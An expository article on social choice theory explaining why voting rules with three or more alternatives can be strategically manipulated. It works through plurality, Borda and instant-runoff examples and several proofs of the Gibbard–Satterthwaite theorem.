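# Why voting rules with three or more alternatives can be manipulated: first-choice ballots, full rankings and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

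## What is a voting rule, and when is it manipulable?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It shows that under any rule for choosing a single winner from three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences, unless one voter is a dictator or some candidate can never win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the theorem in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published it independently in 1975.

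In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) described strategic voting as misrepresenting one's preferences to get an outcome one prefers. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, many voters who liked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader best in the 2000 American presidential election voted for their second choice, usually Al Gore. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is surprisingly broad because it covers every possible way of counting ballots, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Reasoning about all of them at once requires a few definitions.

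### Rankings, profiles and rules

An election in this theory has *n* voters and a finite set *X* of *m* alternatives. The alternatives may be candidates for mayor, sums to spend on a firehouse or versions of an immigration bill (Zwicker 2016, *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*). Each voter has a strict ranking, which orders all the alternatives without ties. The ranking *a-b-c* has *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. A profile is a list of one ranking for each voter, so (*a-b-c*, *b-a-c*) is a profile for two voters. A voting rule is a function that picks one alternative for every profile. This definition includes odd rules, such as electing whatever the oldest voter ranks second.

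The phrase "for every profile" means that voters may hold any strict ranking of the alternatives, an assumption called universal domain. For example, a voter choosing between a low, a medium and a high tax may rank high first, low second and medium last, and the rule must still produce a winner.

Even with three voters and three alternatives, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles and therefore 3²¹⁶ voting rules, a number with more than a hundred digits. Three rules used in practice are enough for most examples.

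Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places. The Borda count is named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With *m* alternatives, it gives an alternative *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place and so on down to 0 for a last place, and elects the one with the most points. In each round of instant-runoff voting, an alternative wins if it is first on more than half the ballots. Otherwise the rule eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the highest remaining alternative on that ballot, and counts again.

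The three can disagree completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | *a-b-c-d* |
| 5 | *b-c-d-a* |
| 4 | *d-b-c-a* |
| 3 | *c-d-a-b* |

Plurality elects *a*, with seven first places. The Borda count elects *b*, with 37 points against 30 for *c*, 24 for *a* and 23 for *d*. Under instant runoff, *c* is eliminated first and its three ballots pass to *d*. Then *b* is eliminated, and its five ballots also pass to *d* because *c* is already out. Although *d* has the lowest Borda score, it beats *a* by 12 to 7 in the final round.

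### Properties a rule may have

Since there are far too many rules to examine one at a time, theorists sort them by their properties.

| Property | A rule has it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onto | every alternative wins at some profile | Plurality is onto; a rule that elects *a* whatever the ballots is not. |
| Anonymous | swapping two voters' ballots never changes the winner | A committee rule that counts the chair's ballot twice is not anonymous. |
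| Neutral | swapping two alternatives on every ballot swaps them in the outcome too | A rule that demands two-thirds support for any change to a constitution is not neutral. |
| Unanimous | an alternative wins whenever every voter ranks it first | Electing the alternative with the fewest first places is not unanimous. |
| Efficient | it never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other one | Plurality is efficient: an alternative that everyone ranks below *x* has no first places. |
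| Dictatorial | it always elects the first choice of one fixed voter | "Elect whatever voter 1 ranks first." |
| Tops-only | its outcome depends only on each voter's first choice | Plurality is tops-only; the Borda count is not, since second places earn points. |

Grossi (2021) notes in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that some of these properties imply others. An efficient rule is unanimous, because if everyone ranks *x* first, any other winner would be worse for everyone. A unanimous rule is onto, because any alternative wins if everyone ranks it first. Being onto is therefore the weakest of the three properties, and the only one the theorem requires.

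The reverse implications do not hold. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2022) uses a status-quo rule that elects *x* if every voter names *x* and otherwise keeps a fixed alternative *a*. This rule is tops-only, anonymous and unanimous. But if one voter ranks *b-c-a* and the other *c-b-a*, their first choices differ, so the rule keeps *a* even though both prefer *b* to *a*. The rule is therefore not efficient. It is also not neutral, because it favours *a*.

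Ordinary committee procedure can also produce an inefficient result. Suppose three members rank four options *b-d-c-a*, *a-b-d-c* and *c-a-b-d*, and the chair holds a series of majority votes between pairs of options. First *a* beats *b*, then *c* beats *a*, then *d* beats *c*, each time by two votes to one. The committee chooses *d*, even though every member prefers *b*.

### Why a rule needs a tie-breaker

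Plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff are not yet voting rules in the strict sense, because each can produce a tie. Two alternatives may tie for first place under plurality or Borda. Under instant runoff, two may tie for last place partway through the count, and which one is eliminated can change the winner.

No formula can eliminate ties while treating all voters and all alternatives alike. Suppose three voters rank *a-b-c*, *b-c-a* and *c-a-b*, and a rule elects *a*. If we replace *a* with *b*, *b* with *c* and *c* with *a* on every ballot, a neutral rule must now elect *b*. But the new ballots are *b-c-a*, *c-a-b* and *a-b-c*, the same three rankings cast by different voters, so an anonymous rule must still elect *a*. The same contradiction follows if the rule first elects *b* or *c*. Zwicker gives the general result, which the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1983: if any whole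 number from 2 to *m* divides the number of voters, no rule with a single winner is anonymous, neutral and efficient.

A tie-breaker that doesn't use chance therefore has to favour some alternative or some voter. Using a fixed order of the alternatives, such as alphabetical order, violates neutrality, and giving one designated voter a casting vote violates anonymity. Many places break ties by chance, as San Teodoro in the Philippines did with a coin toss in its 2013 mayoral election, but a rule that uses chance no longer picks one definite alternative for each profile. In what follows, ties go to whichever tied alternative comes first in a fixed order.

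### What counts as a manipulation

A voter's ballot and her true preference are both rankings, but they can differ because voters may misreport. Here *f* denotes the rule, *Rᵢ* denotes voter *i*'s true ranking and *R₋ᵢ* denotes everyone else's ballots. A false ballot *R′ᵢ* is a manipulation if voter *i*, according to her true ranking, prefers *f*(*R′ᵢ*, *R₋ᵢ*) to *f*(*Rᵢ*, *R₋ᵢ*). A rule is strategy-proof if no voter has a manipulation at any profile; the dictatorial rule in the table is an example. "Manipulation" is a technical term here and implies no moral judgement, as Conitzer and Walsh (2016) stress in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*.

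Suppose nine voters use plurality, with ties going to *a*. Four of them name *a*, four name *b*, and the ninth has the ranking *c-b-a*. If she honestly names *c*, then *a* and *b* tie on four votes and *a* wins, her worst result. If she names *b* instead, *b* wins by five votes to four. Her favourite, *c*, cannot win either way, so she does better by deciding between *a* and *b*.

Zwicker points out that no single voter can manipulate plurality if one compares only profiles with an outright winner. A voter who prefers *y* to the winner *x* is not voting for *x*, so she cannot take a vote away from it, and the most she can do is bring *y* level. With a tie-breaker, drawing level can be enough for *y* to win.

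A group of voters can manipulate the result without relying on a tie-break. In Grossi's version of a case from the Roman Senate, 102 senators wanted to acquit a dead consul's freedmen, 101 wanted to banish them and 100 wanted to execute them. Pliny, who chaired the session and favoured acquittal, demanded a plurality vote. The senators who wanted execution voted for banishment instead, and banishment won. Two of them switching would have been enough, since banishment would then have had 103 votes to acquittal's 102.

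Under the Borda count, a voter can lie in a different way. One voter ranks *a-b-c* and the other *b-a-c*. First, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, and *b* wins ties.

| Ballots | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: *a-b-c*, *b-a-c* | 3 | 3 | 0 | *b*, on the tie-breaker |
| First voter lies: *a-c-b*, *b-a-c* | 3 | 2 | 1 | *a* |
| Both lie: *a-c-b*, *b-c-a* | 2 | 2 | 2 | *b*, on the tie-breaker |

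The first voter keeps her favourite on top and moves its one serious rival to the bottom, which takes a point from *b* and elects *a*. Under plurality the same lie would have no effect, because only first choices count. In the last row, the second voter responds with the same tactic. She gets *b* back, but *c*, which both voters like least, now ties with the other two, and only the tie-breaker keeps it from winning. According to Grossi, the French Academy of Sciences tried the Borda count and dropped it because it was so easy to manipulate. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

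In both examples the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote. The definition assumes this too, since it holds the other ballots fixed when comparing a lie with an honest vote. Grossi considers the assumption unrealistic in general but reasonable for a small committee or an election with good polls. For other settings, Grossi defends it as a worst case, because nobody can tell in advance how much a manipulator will know. Without that knowledge, a lie can backfire. If the other eight voters in the plurality example had split four for *a* and four for *c*, the ninth would have elected *c* by voting honestly, but *a* would have won if she had named *b*.

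Conitzer and Walsh argue that manipulation can do harm because voters may be wrong about which candidates are hopeless. A widely liked candidate can lose because each voter expects the others to abandon the candidate, and the published count will then hide how popular the candidate was. They add that well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, and that everyone spends effort that could have gone elsewhere on guessing. Manipulation may also be harmless, since when supporters of a hopeless candidate switch to one of the two leaders, the result may be the one a runoff would have given. Still, the possible harms are reasons to want a strategy-proof rule if there is one whose drawbacks are tolerable.

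### Majority rule between two alternatives

Majority rule is strategy-proof when there are only two alternatives. Suppose voters choose between *a* and *b*, with any tie going to an alternative fixed in advance. A voter who prefers *a* can misreport her preference only by voting for *b*. This takes one vote from *a* and adds one to *b*, so it can change the winner only from *a* to *b*, which is worse for her. The same argument applies to a voter who prefers *b*.

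The proof requires both a short list of alternatives and a rule under which an extra vote never hurts the alternative that receives it. One rule in Grossi's exercises violates the second condition by electing *a* when an odd number of voters support it and *b* otherwise. If four voters prefer *a* and vote for it, the rule elects *b*, but any one of the four can get *a* elected by voting against it. For an odd number of voters, Grossi derives a converse from a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952: majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that is anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof.

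### The theorem, and what "manipulable" means

The majority argument no longer works with three or more alternatives, because a voter can report something other than the truth or its exact opposite, and she may care which of two alternatives wins even when neither is her favourite. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every onto voting rule for three or more alternatives on the universal domain is either dictatorial or manipulable.

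The converse also holds, because a dictator gets her first choice by reporting it and the other voters cannot affect the outcome, so nobody can gain by lying. Arribillaga and Bonifacio therefore state the result as an equivalence: an onto rule for at least three alternatives is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial. The equivalence requires the rule to be onto, meaning that every alternative wins for some combination of ballots. For example, a group choosing among *a*, *b* and *c* could hold a majority vote between *a* and *b* and ignore *c*. This rule has no dictator and cannot be manipulated, but it is not onto, because *c* could never win even if every voter ranked it first.

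An anonymous rule with two or more voters has no dictator, so the theorem applies to plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff, whatever fixed order breaks their ties. We therefore don't need a separate example to show that each rule can be manipulated.

Calling a rule manipulable is a weaker claim than it may sound. A strategy-proof rule has to withstand every false ballot by every voter at every profile, so a single failure makes a rule manipulable. Endriss (2024) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that rules are open to manipulation in some profiles, not in all. In the plurality example, if six of the nine voters had named *a* and two had named *b*, *a* would have won whatever the ninth voter named. A rule that fails at one profile in a billion is manipulable in the same sense as the Borda count, so the label doesn't indicate how often such profiles occur or how easily a voter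 could recognise one.

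## Why does every non-dictatorial rule based on first choices fail with three alternatives?

The theorem is easiest to prove for tops-only rules, in which each ballot names one alternative. With three voters, *f*(*a*, *b*, *b*) is the winner when voter 1 names *a* and voters 2 and 3 name *b*.

Voters have full rankings in mind even though they name only a first choice. If *c* cannot win, a voter who ranks *c-b-a* wants *b*, while one who ranks *c-a-b* wants *a*. Both cast the same ballot if they are honest, so the outcome cannot depend on which of the two rankings a voter has. The proof uses this fact to show that if a strategy-proof, tops-only rule for at least three alternatives on the universal domain does not pick the same winner at every profile, then one voter always gets whatever she names.

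### Step 1: a voter can reach one outcome or all of them

Suppose every voter except *i* has cast a ballot. Voter *i*'s option set is the set of alternatives she can still elect by naming one thing or another. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, traces this tool to papers by Laffond, by Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, and by Barberà in the early 1980s. (Other papers, including that of Arribillaga and Bonifacio, fix the voter's own ballot instead and ask what the others can still bring about. In this section, an option set always fixes the others' ballots.)

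In the earlier plurality example, where eight voters split evenly between *a* and *b*, the ninth voter elects *b* by naming *b* and elects *a* by naming *a* or *c*. Her option set is therefore {*a*, *b*}.

A strategy-proof rule cannot produce an option set of this kind. Suppose voter *i*'s option set has at least two members but does not include some alternative *x*. If she names *x*, she gets some other alternative *w*. The set also contains an alternative *v* different from *w*. On the universal domain, her true ranking may put *x* first and *v* second. She then prefers *v* to the *w* she gets by voting honestly, and she can get *v* by naming an alternative other than *x*, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Under a strategy-proof rule, each option set therefore contains either a single alternative or all of *X*.

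If it contains all of *X*, the voter must also get exactly what she names. Otherwise, she could elect some *x* only by naming something else, and she would lie whenever *x* was her favourite.

Under a strategy-proof tops-only rule, then, once the others have voted, a voter is either powerless (the same alternative wins whatever she names) or in control (whatever she names wins). The rule cannot, for example, let her choose only between *a* and *b*.

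### Step 2: a voter in control stays in control

Suppose voter *i* is in control when voter *j* names *t*, and *j* then switches to *t′* while everyone else's ballot stays the same. We need to show that *i* is still in control. If she were not, she would be powerless, and some alternative *c* would win whatever she named.

Let *i* name an alternative *x* that is different from both *c* and *t*. With at least three alternatives, there is always one. The winners are then:

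| | *j* names *t* | *j* names *t′* |
|---|---|---|
| *i* names *x* | *x*, because *i* is in control | *c*, because *i* is powerless |

With *i*'s ballot fixed at *x*, voter *j* can change the winner, so *j* is not powerless. By Step 1, *j* must be in control and get whatever she names. But when *j* names *t*, the winner is *x*, which is a contradiction. Voter *i* therefore remains in control whatever *j* names.

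### Step 3: the voter in control is a dictator

Because the winner is not always the same, there are two lists of ballots with different winners. We can turn one list into the other by changing one ballot at a time. At some point the winner changes, when we change the ballot of some voter *i*. Given the others' ballots at that point, she is not powerless, so by Step 1 she is in control.

We can now change the others' ballots, again one at a time, into any other list. By Step 2, *i* remains in control after each change. She therefore gets whatever she names at every profile, so she is a dictator.

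For three voters and three alternatives, there are 27 possible lists of ballots and 3²⁷ tops-only rules, more than seven trillion. Only six are strategy-proof: three that each elect a fixed alternative regardless of the ballots, and three dictatorships.

### Why majority rule survives with two alternatives

Step 2 needs a third alternative because voter *i* names something other than *c* and *t*. Suppose *i*, *j* and a third voter use majority rule to choose between *a* and *b*, and the third voter names *b*. If *j* names *a*, the other two votes are tied, so *i* is in control. If *j* switches to *b*, then *b* has two votes and *i* is powerless. Here *t* is *a* and *c* is *b*, so *i* has no third alternative to name. With two alternatives, voters can therefore gain and lose control as the others' ballots change, and they can share power.

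If we add *c* to the ballot and let ties go to *a*, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose *j* names *a* and the third voter names *b*. Voter *i* can then elect *a* or *b* but not *c*. If she ranks *c-b-a* and truthfully names *c*, the three-way tie goes to *a*, so she does better by naming *b*.

With two alternatives and three voters there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Of these, 20 are strategy-proof, namely those under which an extra vote never hurts the alternative that receives it. Two of the 20 always elect the same alternative and three are dictatorships. The other 15 include majority rule, the rule that elects *a* unless all three voters name *b*, and the rule that elects *a* exactly when the chair and at least one other voter name it.

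The remaining 236 rules show that two alternatives are not enough to guarantee honesty. One of them is a parity rule like the one in Grossi's exercise. It elects *y* if an odd number of voters name *y*, and *x* otherwise. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, apply it to an odd number of voters, which gives it much more desirable properties. It is anonymous, because only the number of votes matters. It is neutral, because exactly one alternative receives an odd number of votes, and that one wins. It is also efficient, because an alternative that everyone names wins.

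Even so, voters can manipulate this rule as before. If two of three voters prefer *y* and name it, either of them can elect *y* by switching to *x*. Every voter can change the outcome at every profile, so her option set is always {*x*, *y*}. But when an odd number of the others name *y*, her vote for *y* elects *x* and her vote for *x* elects *y*, so she can reach both outcomes without being in control in the sense of Step 1.

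### Why ballots with three names cannot settle a choice between two

The proof assumes only that the winner is not always the same, not that every alternative can win. For tops-only rules, its result is therefore stronger than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof tops-only rules are dictatorships and constant rules, which always elect the same alternative. So a tops-only rule that can elect exactly two of three alternatives is manipulable, because it is not constant and a dictator could also elect the third.

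This result does not apply to the earlier example of a majority vote between *a* and *b* that ignores *c*, because that vote uses different ballots. It asks everyone to choose between *a* and *b*, including people whose favourite is *c*. If the ballots record only a first choice among *a*, *b* and *c*, they do not show which of the other two a voter who names *c* prefers.

Suppose one voter names *a*, another names *b* and a third names *c*, and the rule must elect *a* or *b*. It might ignore the third ballot and break the tie, or count it for one of the two. If *a* wins, a third voter who ranks *c-b-a* would have done better to name *b*. If *b* wins, one who ranks *c-a-b* would have done better to name *a*. However the rule counts a ballot for *c*, one of these two kinds of voter has a reason not to name her first choice.

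Weymark defines the tops-only property to refer instead to each voter's first choice among the alternatives that can win. Under this definition, the majority vote between *a* and *b* is tops-only, since *c* cannot win and the rule uses only each voter's favourite of the other two. The two definitions agree for any onto rule. They also agree when a voter's overall favourite determines her favourite among the possible winners. Suppose a council can set a tax anywhere from 10 to 20 per cent, and every voter prefers rates closer to her ideal. A voter whose ideal is 25 per cent must then like 20 per cent best among the possible rates.

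With Weymark's definition, the three steps still work if we replace *X* with the set of possible winners. If three or more alternatives can win, one voter always gets her favourite among them. If only two can win, majority rule and similar rules are possible again. Both conclusions assume that the ballots cover the possible winners.

### What happens without the other assumptions

Each remaining assumption excludes different rules. Without strategy-proofness, plurality satisfies all the rest, and so does the status-quo rule that keeps *a* unless the vote is unanimous. To see how the status-quo rule can be manipulated, suppose there are two voters and one names *b*. The other can elect *a* or *b* but not *c*, so if she ranks *c-b-a* she will name *b* instead of her true first choice. If we allow the winner to be the same at every profile, a rule that always elects *a* satisfies the other assumptions,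 because no voter can affect the result.

If the rule uses full rankings, a majority vote between *a* and *b* becomes possible, but the next section shows that no new strategy-proof onto rule does.

The universal domain matters in Step 1, where the voter has *x* first and *v* second. Excluding a single ranking can be enough to block that step, as Berga, Moreno and Nicolò (2021), in *Undominated rules with three alternatives in an almost unrestricted domain*, show. They assume that voters may have any ranking of three alternatives except *c-a-b*, and consider the following rule:

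- If anyone names *a*, elect *a*.
- If nobody names *a* but someone names *b*, elect *b*.
- If everyone names *c*, elect *c*.

Suppose there are two voters and one names *b*. The other can elect *a* by naming it, but gets *b* if she names either *b* or *c*, so her option set is {*a*, *b*}. On the universal domain, this would make the rule manipulable. Here it doesn't, because a voter whose favourite is *c* would gain by naming *a* only if she ranked *c-a-b*, and nobody has that ranking. Berga and colleagues prove that this is the only onto, anonymous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule for these preferences.

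Berga and colleagues use the French presidential election of 2002 as their motivating case. Jacques Chirac received 19.88% of the first-round vote, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen 16.86% and the socialist Lionel Jospin 16.18%. Chirac then beat Le Pen in the runoff with 82.2%, and they infer from this that almost nobody ranked Jospin first, Le Pen second and Chirac third. If that is the excluded ranking, *c* is Jospin, *a* is Le Pen and *b* is Chirac. Their rule would then elect Le Pen if even one person voted for him. This prevents manipulation, but hardly anyone would adopt the rule for that election. Other limits on preferences allow more sensible rules, as a later section explains.

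Step 3 also needs a finite number of voters, because it moves between profiles by changing one ballot at a time. Suppose instead that there is one voter for each whole number 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the rule elects an alternative if all but finitely many voters name it, and otherwise elects *a*. One ballot can never change the outcome, so nobody can manipulate the rule and nobody is a dictator, even though every alternative can win.

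### Bonifacio's proof: fewer manipulable profiles mean more dictatorial ones

A different proof is based on which voters could change the winner at each profile. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if no voter who misses her first choice can change the winner on her own. A profile can be dictatorial in this sense even if no voter is a dictator. For example, if two of three voters name *a* under plurality and the third names *b*, the profile is dictatorial because the third voter cannot stop *a* from winning. A profile at which everyone has the same first choice is dictatorial under any unanimous rule.

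Bonifacio calls a profile manipulable for a tops-only rule if some voter could gain by lying, either with her actual ranking or with another that has the same first choice. Every profile is then either dictatorial or manipulable, but not both. If a profile is not dictatorial, some voter does not get her first choice and can change the winner from *w* to *v*. Some ranking with the same first choice puts *v* above *w*, and a voter with that ranking would gain by lying. If a profile is dictatorial, the only voters who can change the winner already get their first choice, so they cannot gain by lying.

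With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 possible profiles of rankings. Under plurality with ties going to *a*, 168 of these are dictatorial, because at least two voters share a first choice, which wins, and a voter who named another alternative cannot change the result. At the other 48, all three first choices differ and *a* wins on the tie-breaker. The voter who named *b* could elect *c* by switching to it, so these profiles are manipulable in Bonifacio's sense. At 36 of the 48, at least one voter has a reason to lie because she prefers the alternative she could elect to *a*. At the remaining 12, both voters who miss their first choice rank *a* second, so neither gains by switching.

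The numbers of manipulable and dictatorial profiles always add up to the same total, so a tops-only rule with fewer manipulable profiles has more dictatorial ones. A strategy-proof rule has no manipulable profiles, so all its profiles are dictatorial. To finish the proof, Bonifacio must show that the same voter is the dictator in all of them. This step requires the rule to be efficient, because every profile of a constant rule is also dictatorial.

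Every strategy-proof, onto rule is efficient, meaning that it never elects *w* when everyone prefers *x* to *w*. We first show that such a rule is unanimous, meaning that it elects *x* whenever everyone ranks *x* first. Because the rule is onto, *x* wins at some profile. If the voters then switch one by one to ranking *x* first, *x* must keep winning, since a voter whose switch made *x* lose could restore *x*, now her favourite, by reporting her old ranking. To prove efficiency, suppose *w* wins although everyone prefers *x*, and let the voters change their rankings one by one to put *x* first and *w* second. No change can elect *x*, because a voter with the old ranking would then gain by reporting the new one. No change can elect a third alternative either, because a voter with the new ranking would prefer *w* and could get it by reporting the old one. So *w* still wins when everyone ranks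 *x* first, which contradicts unanimity.

An efficient tops-only rule always elects someone's first choice. If it elected an alternative that nobody named, the same ballots could have come from voters who all rank that alternative last, and they would all prefer any other winner.

Now take two voters and suppose neither is a dictator. Then *q* wins at some pair of ballots (*p*, *q*), so voter 1 misses her first choice, and *r* wins at some pair (*r*, *s*), so voter 2 misses hers. If *p* and *s* differ, consider the pair (*p*, *s*), at which one of those two alternatives must win:

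- If *p* wins, voter 2 misses her first choice but can elect *q* by naming it.
- If *s* wins, voter 1 misses her first choice but can elect *r* by naming it.

In both cases the profile is not dictatorial, which is a contradiction. If *p* and *s* are the same, voter 1 can replace *p* with a third alternative. She was powerless at (*p*, *q*), so *q* still wins, and we can repeat the argument with the new alternative in place of *p*. This replacement is impossible with only two alternatives, which is why two voters can safely elect *a* unless both name *b*.

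For more than two voters, Bonifacio borrows a method from a 2001 proof by the economist Arunava Sen. The method requires two voters to cast identical ballots and treats them as one, which reduces an *n*-voter rule to a rule for *n* − 1 voters. If the smaller rule's dictator is one of the other voters, she is also the dictator of the original rule. If the dictator is the merged pair, the two-voter argument shows that one of the pair decides the outcome whenever we fix everyone else's ballots.

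We must still check that the same member of the pair decides for all such ballots. Suppose voter 1 decides for one list of the others' ballots and voter 2 for another, and let them name different alternatives *p* and *q*. Starting from the first list, where *p* wins, change the other voters' ballots one by one to a third alternative *z*. Each change either leaves the winner the same or makes *z* win, since a voter who names *z* and misses it is powerless. So the final winner is *p* or *z*. Starting from the second list, the same changes show that the final winner is *q* or *z*. Both routes end at the same profile, so *z* wins there. Voter 2 has missed her first choice and is powerless, so *z* still wins if she switches her ballot to *p*. But then the merged pair names *p* and fails to elect it, which is a contradiction.

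Demuynck's lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), present Sen's original version, which uses whole rankings throughout. Its two-voter part first shows that one of the two first choices always wins, then goes through seven cases to identify the dictator. The three-step proof above is shorter than either of these proofs, does not merge voters or assume efficiency, and also covers constant rules. Bonifacio's approach has the advantage of also describing rules that are not strategy-proof, since it shows how many dictatorial profiles a rule must gain for each manipulable profile it loses.

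Bonifacio (2026), *Dictatorial profiles*, uses the same idea to prove Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result for rules that produce a group ranking instead of a single winner. In that proof, a profile is dictatorial if the group ranking matches some voter's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can single-handedly change the group ranking. The proof also requires at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters.

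## Why does reading whole rankings not help?

The proof for tops-only rules works because a first choice does not reveal the rest of a ranking. With full rankings, a supporter of *c* can take part honestly in a majority vote between *a* and *b*, because the ballot shows which of the two they prefer.

Voters can again gain by misreporting their preferences once *c* can win as well. Suppose two voters submit rankings, and the rule elects *c* if both rank it first. Otherwise, it elects whichever of *a* and *b* more voters prefer, with ties going to *a*. If one voter ranks *b-c-a* and the other *c-a-b*, then *a* and *b* tie and *a* wins. The first voter would do better to report *c-b-a*, because *c* would then win and she prefers *c* to *a*. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every rule under which at least three alternatives can win sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting, unless a single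 voter always determines the winner.

### The theorem and its history

The theorem usually states that, with at least three alternatives and the universal domain, every strategy-proof onto rule is dictatorial. Weymark gives a stronger version that counts only the alternatives that can win. If a rule is strategy-proof and has at least three possible winners, the same voter always gets her favourite among them.

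The stronger version also covers ballots that include an alternative that can never win. A committee choosing among *a*, *b* and *c* could ask its members to rank a dummy alternative *d* as well. The rule would then not be onto, so the usual form of the theorem would not apply directly. If a voter could change the winner from *x* to *y* by moving only *d* in their ranking, the rankings before and after the move would agree on which of *x* and *y* is better. A voter whose true ranking led to the worse of the two would gain by reporting the other ranking. A strategy-proof rule must therefore ignore the position of *d*. Deleting *d* from the ballots leaves an onto rule for three alternatives, and the usual form applies to this rule.

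Several people suspected the result before anyone proved it. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), the economist William Vickrey remarked in 1960 that rules meeting two of the conditions in Arrow's theorem are "also immune to strategy". In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured essentially the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A correct proof took at least another decade to appear, as Endriss (2019) notes in *Automated Reasoning for SCT*.

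In 1973 Gibbard proved the theorem by turning a voting rule into a method for producing group rankings and then applying Arrow's theorem. In 1975 Satterthwaite showed that a strategy-proof voting rule yields a group-ranking method that meets Arrow's conditions, and that such a method yields a strategy-proof voting rule. Later proofs do not use Arrow's theorem. The one below follows Sen's, in Demuynck's version, but replaces Sen's seven cases with the result for tops-only rules.

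### Step 1: a strategy-proof rule is monotonic

Suppose *x* wins and some voters then change their ballots without moving any alternative from below *x* to above it. They may move others from above *x* to below it. A rule is monotonic if *x* still wins after every such change.

Monotonicity is much more demanding than the requirement that an extra vote never hurts the alternative that receives it. Plurality meets that requirement but is not monotonic. In the earlier example with nine voters, four named *a*, four named *b*, and the ninth ranked *c-b-a*, so *a* won on the tie-breaker. If the ninth voter switches to *b-c-a*, no alternative has moved above *a* on her ballot, because *a* was already last. A monotonic rule would still elect *a*, but plurality elects *b*.

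We can prove that a strategy-proof rule is monotonic by changing one ballot at a time. Suppose a voter's switch from ranking *R* to ranking *R′* changed the winner from *x* to *y*. Then *y* must be below *x* in *R*, or a voter whose true ranking is *R* would gain by reporting *R′*. By assumption, *y* is also below *x* in *R′*, so a voter whose true ranking is *R′* would gain by reporting *R* to get *x*, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

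Two voters and three alternatives give 36 profiles, and monotonicity links the outcomes at many of them. If *a* wins when the voters rank *b-a-c* and *c-a-b*, it must also win whenever the first voter ranks *a* above *c* and the second ranks *a* above *b*. Each voter has three such rankings, so *a* wins at all nine of these profiles.

### Step 2: the rule is unanimous and efficient

The previous section proved both properties directly, but monotonicity gives a shorter proof. The rule is onto, so each alternative *x* wins at some profile. By monotonicity, *x* still wins if every voter moves it to the top, however they rank the others. The rule is therefore unanimous.

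To prove efficiency, suppose two voters rank *a-b-c* and *c-a-b*, and the rule elects *b* although both prefer *a*. Now suppose the second voter moves *a* to the top, giving *a-c-b*. Both ballots still have the same alternatives below *b*, so *b* must still win. But both voters now rank *a* first, so *a* must win, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any number of voters and alternatives whenever everyone prefers some *x* to the winner.

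### Step 3: with two voters, one of the first choices wins

Two voters with different favourites may share an acceptable second choice. Suppose they rank *a-c-b* and *b-c-a*, and the rule elects the compromise, *c*. The table shows what must then happen if each voter can also lower *c* to last place.

| | Voter 2 reports *b-c-a* | Voter 2 reports *b-a-c* |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 reports *a-c-b* | *c* | *a* |
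| Voter 1 reports *a-b-c* | *b* | contradiction |

In the lower left cell, both voters prefer *b* to *c*, so an efficient rule cannot elect *c*. It cannot elect *a* either, because voter 1 could then lie in the upper left cell to get *a* instead of *c*. The rule must therefore elect *b*. By the same reasoning, *a* wins in the upper right cell.

From the upper right cell to the lower right, voter 1 changes her ballot but keeps *a* first, so by monotonicity *a* still wins. From the lower left cell to the lower right, voter 2 keeps *b* first, so *b* still wins. But *a* and *b* cannot both win in the lower right cell, so the rule could not have elected *c*.

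With more alternatives, voter 1 moves *b* up to second place and voter 2 moves *a* up to second place, and the argument is the same. The Borda count with four alternatives shows the problem in a familiar rule:

| Ballots | Points for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| *a-c-d-b*, *b-c-d-a* | 3, 3, 4, 2 | *c* |
| *a-b-c-d*, *b-c-d-a* | 3, 5, 3, 1 | *b* |
| *a-c-d-b*, *b-a-c-d* | 5, 3, 3, 1 | *a* |
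| *a-b-c-d*, *b-a-c-d* | 5, 5, 2, 0 | *a* or *b*, on the tie-breaker |

Suppose the voters' true rankings are those in the last row. If the tie-breaker favours *a*, voter 2 can elect *b* by reporting *b-c-d-a*. If it favours *b*, voter 1 can elect *a* by reporting *a-c-d-b*. In each case, the voter lies by moving the rival to the bottom. When a rule uses lower rankings to find compromises, voters can also use those rankings to hurt a rival's chances.

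### Step 4: the rest of the ranking has no effect

Suppose voter 1 keeps *z* first and rearranges the rest of her ballot, and the winner changes. By Step 3, each winner is one of the two voters' first choices, so *z* wins with one of voter 1's ballots and voter 2's favourite wins with the other. If voter 1's true ranking is the one that makes *z* lose, she does better by submitting the other. Under a strategy-proof rule, then, such a rearrangement cannot change the winner. The same holds for voter 2, so the rule is tops-only, meaning that the winner depends only on the voters' first choices.

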